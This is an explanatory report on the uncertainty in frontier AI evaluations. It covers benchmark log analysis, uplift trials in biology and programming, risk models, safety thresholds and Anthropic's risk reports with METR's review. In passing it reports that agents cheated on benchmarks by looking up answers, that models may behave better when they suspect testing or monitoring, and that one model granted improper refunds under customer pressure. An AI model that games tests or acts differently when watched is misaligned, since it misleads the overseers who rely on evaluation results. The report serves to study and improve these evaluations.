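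*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles simulated airline customers, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. In some, the official answer broke the airline's policy. The usual score is the share of tasks an agent gets right five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

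In tasks, that is a change from 10.4 out of 50 to 10 out of 25, so the agents almost never passed the faulty ones consistently. The researchers had started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, which is a good way to find scores that are too low but would miss a task that agents pass for the wrong reason. They also cite a scoring error that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

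Checking the logs can also lower a score. In other benchmarks, agents have found the answers in online blogs or copied a fix from a project's later history. If the hotel developer's logs show that tool crashes caused three of the model's ten failures and refusals caused two, the model can truly solve between 30 and 35 puzzles. The developer should fix the tool, use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and rerun those five puzzles. If the logs also show that the model looked up one of its 30 solutions, the lower end of the range falls to 29.

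The researchers recommend checking a language model's reading of the logs against human judgements, and comparing how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If agents cheat only in runs they fail anyway, the cheating hasn't inflated the score.

Assessors can also read the logs to see how a model responds to users who are more stubborn than the testers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on the corrected airline tasks. But when simulated customers pushed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

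### Fine-tuning and later improvements

Fine-tuning, or further training, can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. It can also create new ones, as *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out. If the hotel developer trains its model on worked solutions to similar puzzles and the score rises from 30 to 35, some of the increase may come from skill the model didn't have before.

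For a risk assessment, it matters more whether an attacker could do the same training. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are available for download, so the developer of such a model should use the higher score. If customers can reach the model only through a web service without fine-tuning, a score of 35 probably overstates what they can get it to do, although better prompts and tools may later make up part of the difference.

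Assessors can allow for later improvements by looking at how much an older model improved after release. Suppose the hotel developer's previous model solved 20 of the 40 puzzles at release, and 26 a year later with tools that had since become public. The developer could add the same six puzzles to the new model's 30, for an estimate of 36. Or it could assume that later tools will fix the same share of the new model's ten failures as they did of the old model's, which was 30%, for an estimate of 33.

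The puzzles that a stronger model still fails are probably harder, which favours the lower estimate. But newer models have tended to gain more from extra computation, which favours the higher one. The developer has little reason to trust either number alone, so it should use the full range in the rest of the assessment. It also shouldn't add the four puzzles from the slope calculation to that range, since some of the old model's gain may have come from larger budgets.

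Organisations differ in how far they allow for users and attackers unlike their testers. Starace notes that METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds. For the paper that introduced them, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning the scaffolds for two models and less on the others. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks, and to predict results at larger budgets from runs at smaller ones.

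Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to a "safety buffer", apparently to allow for capability gains after an assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company a score of only 25% for this part. It called for details of which improvements the company had considered and what forecasts showed that the buffer was wide enough.

### Do people gain as much as the scores suggest?

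Uplift studies usually assign people or tasks at random to work with or without a model, because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than those who don't.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran METR's first trial of this kind, which found the 19% slowdown that Bengio and colleagues cite. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers calculated

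effect = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted it for the expected difficulty of each task. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed they had saved 20%. A survey of satisfied users would therefore have got even the direction of the effect wrong.

The result applies to experts working on code they know well. Becker and colleagues say it doesn't show that AI is unhelpful in other settings, or that later models wouldn't speed up the same experts.

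In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten programmers from the original trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR (2026) calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any change.

The weakness came largely from the programmers' growing reluctance to work without AI. Some declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without it, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If a programmer has ten equally long tasks and AI would halve the time needed for four of them, the true saving is 20%. If the programmer keeps two of those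 four out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 12.5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative public trial on biological misuse, run in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either leading models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that mimic a workflow with both medical and harmful uses. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

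Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

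The trial is more informative about the absolute change. The published counts give a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points for the difference in completion rates. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a 15-point difference well outside that interval. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the result and saw each other's predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

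Computer-based tests produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight biology benchmarks, using models of roughly the same generation. AI multiplied their accuracy by 4.16, according to the comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing written, screen-based and laboratory estimates directly, because they measure different things. The estimates therefore don't show that laboratory work removes two-thirds of the benefit. Ratios also depend on the starting success rate. An increase from 2% to 8% and one from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but the second produces ten times as many additional successes.

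Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect. One is that benchmarks contain questions written by experts, while novices may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. The other explanation is that participants used the models poorly. For example, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

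The second explanation means that an uplift study can have its own elicitation gap. The study measures the model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it, so it may underestimate the uplift for people with more practice or better tools. Hong and colleagues say their estimate may not be suitable as a worst case.

### What has to match for a trial to transfer?

Random assignment doesn't show that a trial's result holds for other people or conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state the population, task, setting and AI system their findings are meant to cover, and treats a single study as evidence about "a specific configuration".

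The laboratory trial shows why each of these matters.

- **Population:** Most participants were students whom the researchers paid by the hour. Trained biologists start with more skill, and could gain either less or more from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate results for different types of user, since an organised group can pool its skills and an insider can get past checks that would stop a stranger.
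- **Task:** The researchers simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. That makes success in the trial easier than success in reality.
- **Setting:** The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would have to find or build. On the other hand, they could work only in four-hour sessions and could not ask another person for help.
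- **AI system:** They used models from mid-2025 through ordinary chat interfaces, without specialised biological tools.

The differences in task and setting don't all bias the result in the same direction, so an assessor can't correct for them with a single factor. An assessor does better to ask which of them could reverse the decision. If a developer is relying on the trial to show that its own model gives novices little help, the most serious mismatch is that the trial used an older model, because a newer one could make fewer of the errors that held the participants back.

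Trial results go out of date quickly. Four frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running (METR, 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Users also become more skilled, which changes the effect even if the model stays the same. METR's second trial showed that a fair comparison group becomes harder to recruit once people are used to working with AI.

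METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check what benchmark scores mean. Developers could then rely on benchmarks for the models released in between. This approach works only if a company can tighten its safeguards when a later trial finds a problem, which it can't do for weights people have already downloaded.

Developers' own trials are usually much smaller. The AI company Reflection compared novices using its unreleased model, Beam, with novices using a rival model, Kimi K3. Using a rival model as the baseline, instead of the internet alone, helps show Beam's marginal risk in NIST's sense. But the participants only wrote plans, all for a single biological agent, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the results were not statistically significant. Such a trial can't rule out a moderate effect, though it can reveal a very large one.

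### When a benchmark, a red team and an uplift study disagree

Suppose the hotel developer has finished three tests of its new model. The benchmark result looks alarming, the red team's result looks worse, and the uplift study's result looks reassuring.

| Test | Result | What the developer can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The model alone solves 30 of 40 puzzles; a typical professional solves 24 | The model has much of the technical skill, and lack of skill is no longer a reason to call it safe | Whether it can break into a real system or help a person do so |
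| Expert red team | Professionals using the model without refusals get into 8 of 10 copies of booking systems | Skilled people can succeed while using the model | How many they would have entered without it, and whether safeguards would stop them |
| Uplift study | 6 of 100 novices with the model get in within a week, and 4 of 100 without it | Novices like these probably gain no more than about 9 percentage points | What experts, or novices with better tools, would gain |

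The three results don't contradict each other, but averaging them would be meaningless because one is a machine's score, one is experts' success rate, and one is the difference between two groups of novices. The uplift study is less reassuring than its two-point difference suggests. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −5 to +9 points, so the model might have tripled the novices' success rate.

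The developer still doesn't know whether the model helps experts, or whether it could help novices who had better tools. Two further tests would address this. In the first, similar professionals attack the same ten copies without the model. If they get into three, the model probably helps experts, although with so few attempts the difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). If they get into eight, the red team succeeded through its own skill, and the model added little.

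In the second test, another 100 novices receive the model inside a ready-made hacking agent that plans the attack and runs the tools for them. If 30 of them get in, the original uplift study was accurate for people typing into a chat window, but it would no longer be a reliable estimate of the risk once somebody published such an agent. The developer should then base its estimate for novices on the 30%, unless it has safeguards that would also work against the agent. If only five or six get in, there is much stronger evidence that novices gain little, but the result still isn't evidence about experts.

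## How does the uncertainty enter the risk estimate and the release decision?

To estimate risk from a test result, the developer must also estimate how many people will try to cause harm and how much damage each success would do. A risk model combines these estimates with the test result, and the developer compares the output with the most risk it will accept. Following established standards, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates risk analysis, which estimates likelihood and consequences, from risk evaluation, which applies criteria set in advance to decide whether the risk is acceptable. A developer can analyze the risk carefully and still ignore the uncertainty when evaluating it, by comparing only its best estimate with the limit.

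### From a success rate to incidents per year

Suppose the hotel developer's tests put a determined intruder's chance of success with the model at 2%, and the developer expects 20 such attempts a year. That gives

20 × 0.02 = 0.4 incidents a year

or one every two and a half years. If real conditions could change the success rate by a factor between 0.3 and 3, the range is 0.12 to 1.2. A developer that accepts an average of one incident a year is within its limit on the central estimate and over it on the upper one, so it needs a rule about which of the two to use.

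The number of attempts is also uncertain. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 40, and 90% sure that the factor lies between 0.3 and 3. Using the two lowest values and then the two highest gives a range of 0.06 to 2.4 incidents. But if the two quantities are unrelated, they are unlikely to be extreme at the same time.

Risk modellers handle this with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each quantity from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If both quantities follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall between about 0.1 and 1.5 incidents a year, and about 12% exceed the limit of one.

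The developer can now set a rule, such as releasing the model only if the chance of exceeding the limit is below 5%. The hotel model fails that rule, although its central estimate is less than half the limit. It would meet the rule if safeguards stopped about a third of the successful attacks.

That conclusion depends on the two quantities being unrelated. Criminals may try more often when they find that a model works well, which would make both quantities high at once. If the two always rose and fell together, the range would be the full 0.06 to 2.4, the chance of exceeding the limit would be about 19%, and the safeguards would have to stop nearly 60% of successful attacks.

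*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current risk models assume their quantities are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Correcting for this is laborious because every pair of quantities has to be considered, and the number of pairs rises from ten in a risk model with five quantities to 45 in one with ten.

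### Published risk models

In 1975, US regulators estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear power plant by breaking the accident into steps and giving each step a probability. Jackson and colleagues describe two recent attempts to adapt this method to AI.

Murray and colleagues published the first in 2025. They choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. For each scenario they estimate how often someone starts an attack, how likely the whole chain of steps is to succeed, and how much harm follows. Historical data supply a baseline without AI. Experts then look at a model's benchmark scores and estimate how much a model with those scores would change each quantity. The researchers fit a curve to the experts' answers for each probability and combine the curves by simulation to get a range for the expected damage per year.

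In a companion study, Barrett and colleagues applied this to cyberattacks, using two benchmarks of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. In their model, AI could change the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step, and the harm per attack. They found that AI increased the risk across types of attack, in some scenarios mainly by helping people do things they couldn't do before, and in others mainly by letting them do more of what they already did.

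A pre-deployment evaluation usually provides evidence about only the third of those four quantities, the success rate. If a model raised the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the success rate by 50% each, the number of successful attacks would rise by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. A developer that measured only the success rate would expect a factor of 1.5.

The second approach, which Jackson and other colleagues published in 2026, uses a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network can include defenders as well as attackers, and it outputs the probability that a threat crosses a stated threshold. New evidence, such as a red-team result, updates the probabilities throughout the network. However, a standard network can't contain loops, such as defenders adapting to attackers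 who then adapt to them. It also needs many numbers, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes requires 1,024 separate probabilities, most of which experts would have to guess.

Wisakanto and colleagues avoid some of that guesswork by placing risks in broad bands and recording the assumptions behind each placement. Bands are less useful for a rule like the 5% one above, but they don't imply more precision than the evidence supports.

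### Can anyone check a risk model against outcomes?

Models of AI catastrophes can't be checked against past events the way insurers check flood models, because the catastrophes haven't happened and there are few good records of near misses. A critic can therefore say that these models turn guesses into official-looking numbers. Jackson and colleagues largely accept the problem. They held a workshop where 22 experts on risk modelling, AI safety, cybersecurity and governance proposed several partial substitutes for this check but didn't resolve the problem.

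In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes one input at a time to see how much the result moves. In the hotel model, about three-quarters of the variance in the result (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the difference between test and use, and a quarter from the number of attempts, so the developer would learn more from a more realistic test than from a better count of criminals. A related check is whether the inputs rank in the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. A model can be stable on both checks and still be wrong.

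The workshop also proposed testing individual steps in the chain, for instance with uplift studies. The laboratory trial with 153 novices shows why this is useful, because a risk model built on the experts' forecast would have overstated the success rate with AI about fivefold. Estimates for other steps that rest only on expert opinion may also be wrong.

Some modellers use language models in place of human experts, which is much cheaper. The models' estimates often correlate well with human estimates, but that doesn't show that either are right. Using AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI systems are is also circular, which is a particular problem if a future model has some reason to give a low estimate.

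Participants expected the field to need several models of the same risk. If models with different assumptions give similar estimates, those estimates deserve more confidence. Even when the estimates differ, the models may still show that the same safeguard helps most. Similar results justify less confidence if all the models take their inputs from the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

Finally, modellers can list every assumption, with the evidence for it, and revise the model when one fails. This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because a developer can check many assumptions long before a catastrophe. The hotel developer, for example, can count attempted break-ins rather than wait for a serious one to test its estimate.

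None of this accounts for scenarios that the modellers left out. The workshop concluded that, because of such omissions, many current methods may in effect give only lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound shows where some of the danger lies, which is enough for choosing between two safeguards, but it is a poor basis for approving a release, which needs an upper bound.

### Thresholds below the danger level

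To make release decisions, developers have mostly defined dangerous levels of capability and decided in advance what safeguards a model at each level needs, rather than relying on numerical risk models. Uncertainty then enters the decision through the choice of which test results trigger action, and through how developers handle inconclusive tests.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold below each critical level, and the gap between the two acts as a margin. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. The first version of the framework, from 2024, called for testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning progress, but it asked only for an "adequate" buffer, without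 giving its size.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Some definitions of these levels include numbers. For example, Critical capability in AI research means producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. That version gives no figure for a margin below either level.

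Anthropic once stated a margin as a number. Its first policy, in 2023, planned for a buffer of six times the effective compute between the point where its tests would raise an alarm and the point of danger, with new tests after every fourfold increase. This buffer protects against a model improving between two tests, but not directly against a test that misses what the model can already do. To express such an error as a multiple of compute, the company would need evidence like that in the earlier sections.

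A capability threshold leaves out the number of attackers and the harm per attack, so none of these numbers is a margin as the NIST and EU texts use the term. Without a risk model, a company can't convert a distance below the threshold into a number of incidents.

### Safeguards for a danger that nobody has demonstrated

When tests are inconclusive, the decision depends on whether the developer adds safeguards only if the evidence shows that the model is dangerous, or adds them unless the evidence shows that it is safe. The hotel model has a 12% chance of exceeding the limit. The developer would release it without further safeguards under the first rule, but not under the second if it requires 95% confidence that the model stays within the limit.

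Anthropic applied the second rule in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had enough chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability to need the stricter safeguards called ASL-3. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not for Opus 4, so it released Opus 4 with those safeguards. OpenAI did much the same two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

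Simple arithmetic supports the precaution. Let q be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss that the safeguards would then prevent, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

q × L > C

Suppose safeguards would cost $2 million a year in computation and lost business, and would prevent an average of $500 million a year in losses if the danger is real. They are worthwhile if q, the probability that the danger is real, is above 0.4%. A few weeks of testing can rarely bring q that low.

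The rule's weakness is that almost no test can completely rule out a danger. A developer that applied it consistently would add more safeguards as its models improved, and the burden on legitimate users would grow. The developer also has to trust the safeguards. Both companies released their models while still uncertain about what the models could do, and relied on filters whose effectiveness was also uncertain.

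That second kind of uncertainty mattered in a case described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not been running on its exchanges with contractors. It afterwards revised its February risk rating, which had wrongly assumed that the safeguard was on. More realistic tests of the model would not have revealed the error.

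### What can a staged release teach?

A developer can also release a model to a few users first, as Anthropic did with invitation-only access to Mythos 5. In 2019, OpenAI instead released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it watched for misuse.

A limited release reduces the harm an error can do, but it also reduces what the developer can learn. If the hotel developer first offers its model to a tenth of its customers for six months, it should expect one determined attempt and 0.02 successful ones. This stage would almost certainly pass without incidents whether the estimate was right or three times too low.

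The developer can learn more by watching events that are common enough to count. For example, it can measure how often users ask for help with an intrusion, how often the filters stop them, and how far they get when the filters don't. The users in the first stage should also resemble those in the next one. If the developer chose the first users because it trusts them, their good behaviour is weak evidence of how everyone else will behave.

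Staging works only when the developer can stop, so publishing the weights is always the last stage.

### Arguments in numbered claims

For some risks, a company can't estimate a success rate. The main example is misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) instead makes a structured argument, with eight numbered claims supporting its conclusion and separate evidence for each. The first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Others concern the harm expected from known faults, the chance of severe undiscovered faults, and whether monitoring and other safeguards would catch them.

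The argument's structure lets a critic challenge one claim and see what depends on it. Anthropic also lists the argument's limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The uncertainty in such an argument is expressed in words, and the separate judgments have to be combined somehow. Anthropic's third claim is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes of the current models, and the company's alignment tests. Each line of evidence on its own supports only a judgment of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

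Four modest pieces of evidence can together make a strong case. Suppose someone starts with even odds and each piece cuts the odds to a quarter of what they were. If the pieces are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 256. But if all four depend on the same false assumption, for instance that models don't behave better when they suspect a test, they might justify no reduction. The real case lies between these two, because the training processes are a different kind of evidence from the test results, but earlier models' good records came partly from similar tests. Shared assumptions cause the same problem in a structured argument as correlated quantities do in a risk model.

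Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). AI/TLDR's *Daily Digest* (2026) describes this as an adjustment for uncertainty, not the result of a failed test, and says Anthropic pointed to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The change shows that doubt about the tests can change a verbal rating, but a reader can't tell how much doubt it takes to raise the rating by one level.

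### How METR corrected Anthropic's August report

The August report also covered the risk from automated AI research. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this risk at the point where AI contributions double the pace at which the company's models improve. The public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR read a private version and other internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely to be too high than too low. The private version also described exceeding two overall as "plausible", which the public version left out. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

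In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

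The two organisations therefore disagreed little about the central estimate. The correction concerned the uncertainty, which the public wording had removed. A figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of two, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's later estimate of progress since October 2025 is also about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. If the August estimate was equally uncertain, Anthropic would have needed a central estimate of about 1.3 to keep the upper end of the range below two.

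An outside reviewer could find this only because it had seen the private version. The terms of METR's access let Anthropic redact any information that wasn't public, and let METR say when a redaction affected its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The public can therefore read METR's conclusion but can't check much of the evidence behind it.

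Other reviews have had less access. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a reviewer who sees only the company's report can find a weak inference more easily than a missing fact, such as that a filter was switched off.

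Outside review has also led to changes in the report text. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report, the second of which anticipated changes to the public report. Since April, Anthropic's policy has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, request such reviews and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. The practice is newer at other companies. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside companies.

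### A threshold met by expectation

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

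The policy allows this because the threshold applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling. For the threshold to apply, it must also be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or computation, accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Counting what a developer expects, and not only what it has observed, allows for evidence that arrives late. By the time a benchmark shows that a model improved quickly, the research behind the model is already finished. Anthropic added to its filing on 2 November that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. A developer that waits to observe an acceleration loses part of its safety margin to the delay.

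An expected acceleration is harder to check than one that has already occurred, because METR could examine data on the latter. The filing doesn't name any future models or give a size or date for the expected acceleration, as Zinner notes. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment also included forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic was being cautious or reporting what its forecasts had shown for some time.

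Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 even though it met the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, calls for closer recording of AI development, security research, systematic alignment assessments and further risk reports. The policy first sets out stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone, and then separately presents the company's own roadmap and rules for its risk reports.

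This links evidence to action more loosely than the 2025 policy did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which discusses the first policy of this kind, finds it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. GovAI also notes that the risk reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

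### What monitoring after release can correct

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring after release as a necessary complement to tests before release, which mostly take place in controlled settings. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Monitoring can show whether a predicted risk appears, and developers can use the results to improve their next tests.

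How quickly it can do this depends on how common the harm is. If the hotel developer's true rate is λ incidents a year and incidents are independent, the chance of a year without any is e^(−λ).

| True rate per year | Chance of no incident in one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 89% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 30% |
| 1.2 | 30% | 3% |

A first year without incidents is about three times as likely at the lowest rate as at the highest, so it is only weak evidence for the lowest rate. Three years without incidents would be strong evidence, but the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. Two incidents in the first year would point clearly to the highest rate, but two hotels would already have lost their guests' data.

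The calculation assumes that the developer hears of every incident. If it hears of only half, a year without a reported incident is less than twice as likely at the lowest rate as at the highest. Rao and colleagues give many reasons to expect that developers will miss incidents. Developers often don't know how customers use their models unless the companies in between tell them. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and no central body collects the reports. One workshop participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not be visible in any single case.

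Even with complete records, someone has to decide which outputs were wrong, and the correct answers may become known late or never. Monitoring for gradual change also needs a baseline and a threshold for action. A developer that sets neither before release can explain away each small change. If a model behaves better when it detects monitoring, the monitoring results can be misleading, just as evaluation awareness can make test results misleading before release.

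Monitoring therefore works best for frequent and reversible failures. If a chatbot gives wrong opening hours once in fifty answers, its developer can measure the rate within days and fix the error. For rare and severe harms, the useful signals are events that come before the harm, such as attempts to cause it. Suppose the hotel developer expected five determined attempts in the first three months but counts 15, none of them successful. Its estimate rises from 0.4 to 1.2 incidents a year, and it can still tighten the filters or restrict access.

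Correcting a problem after release comes too late if the first sign of it is the harm itself, or if the developer can no longer act. Participants in the NIST workshops singled out models with downloadable weights, whose later uses are hard to trace. Developers of these models need a safety margin before release that covers the problems other developers could correct afterwards.

### What do US law and the White House commitments require?

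New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to have and disclose safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. According to Jackson and colleagues, SB 53 leaves the methods of assessment largely undefined. It sets no standard for how closely a developer's tests should resemble real use or how large a safety margin the developer should leave.

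The White House commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These steps affect who checks a company's work but don't address the conditions under which it tests its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and could cover test conditions if the auditors need criteria to audit against.
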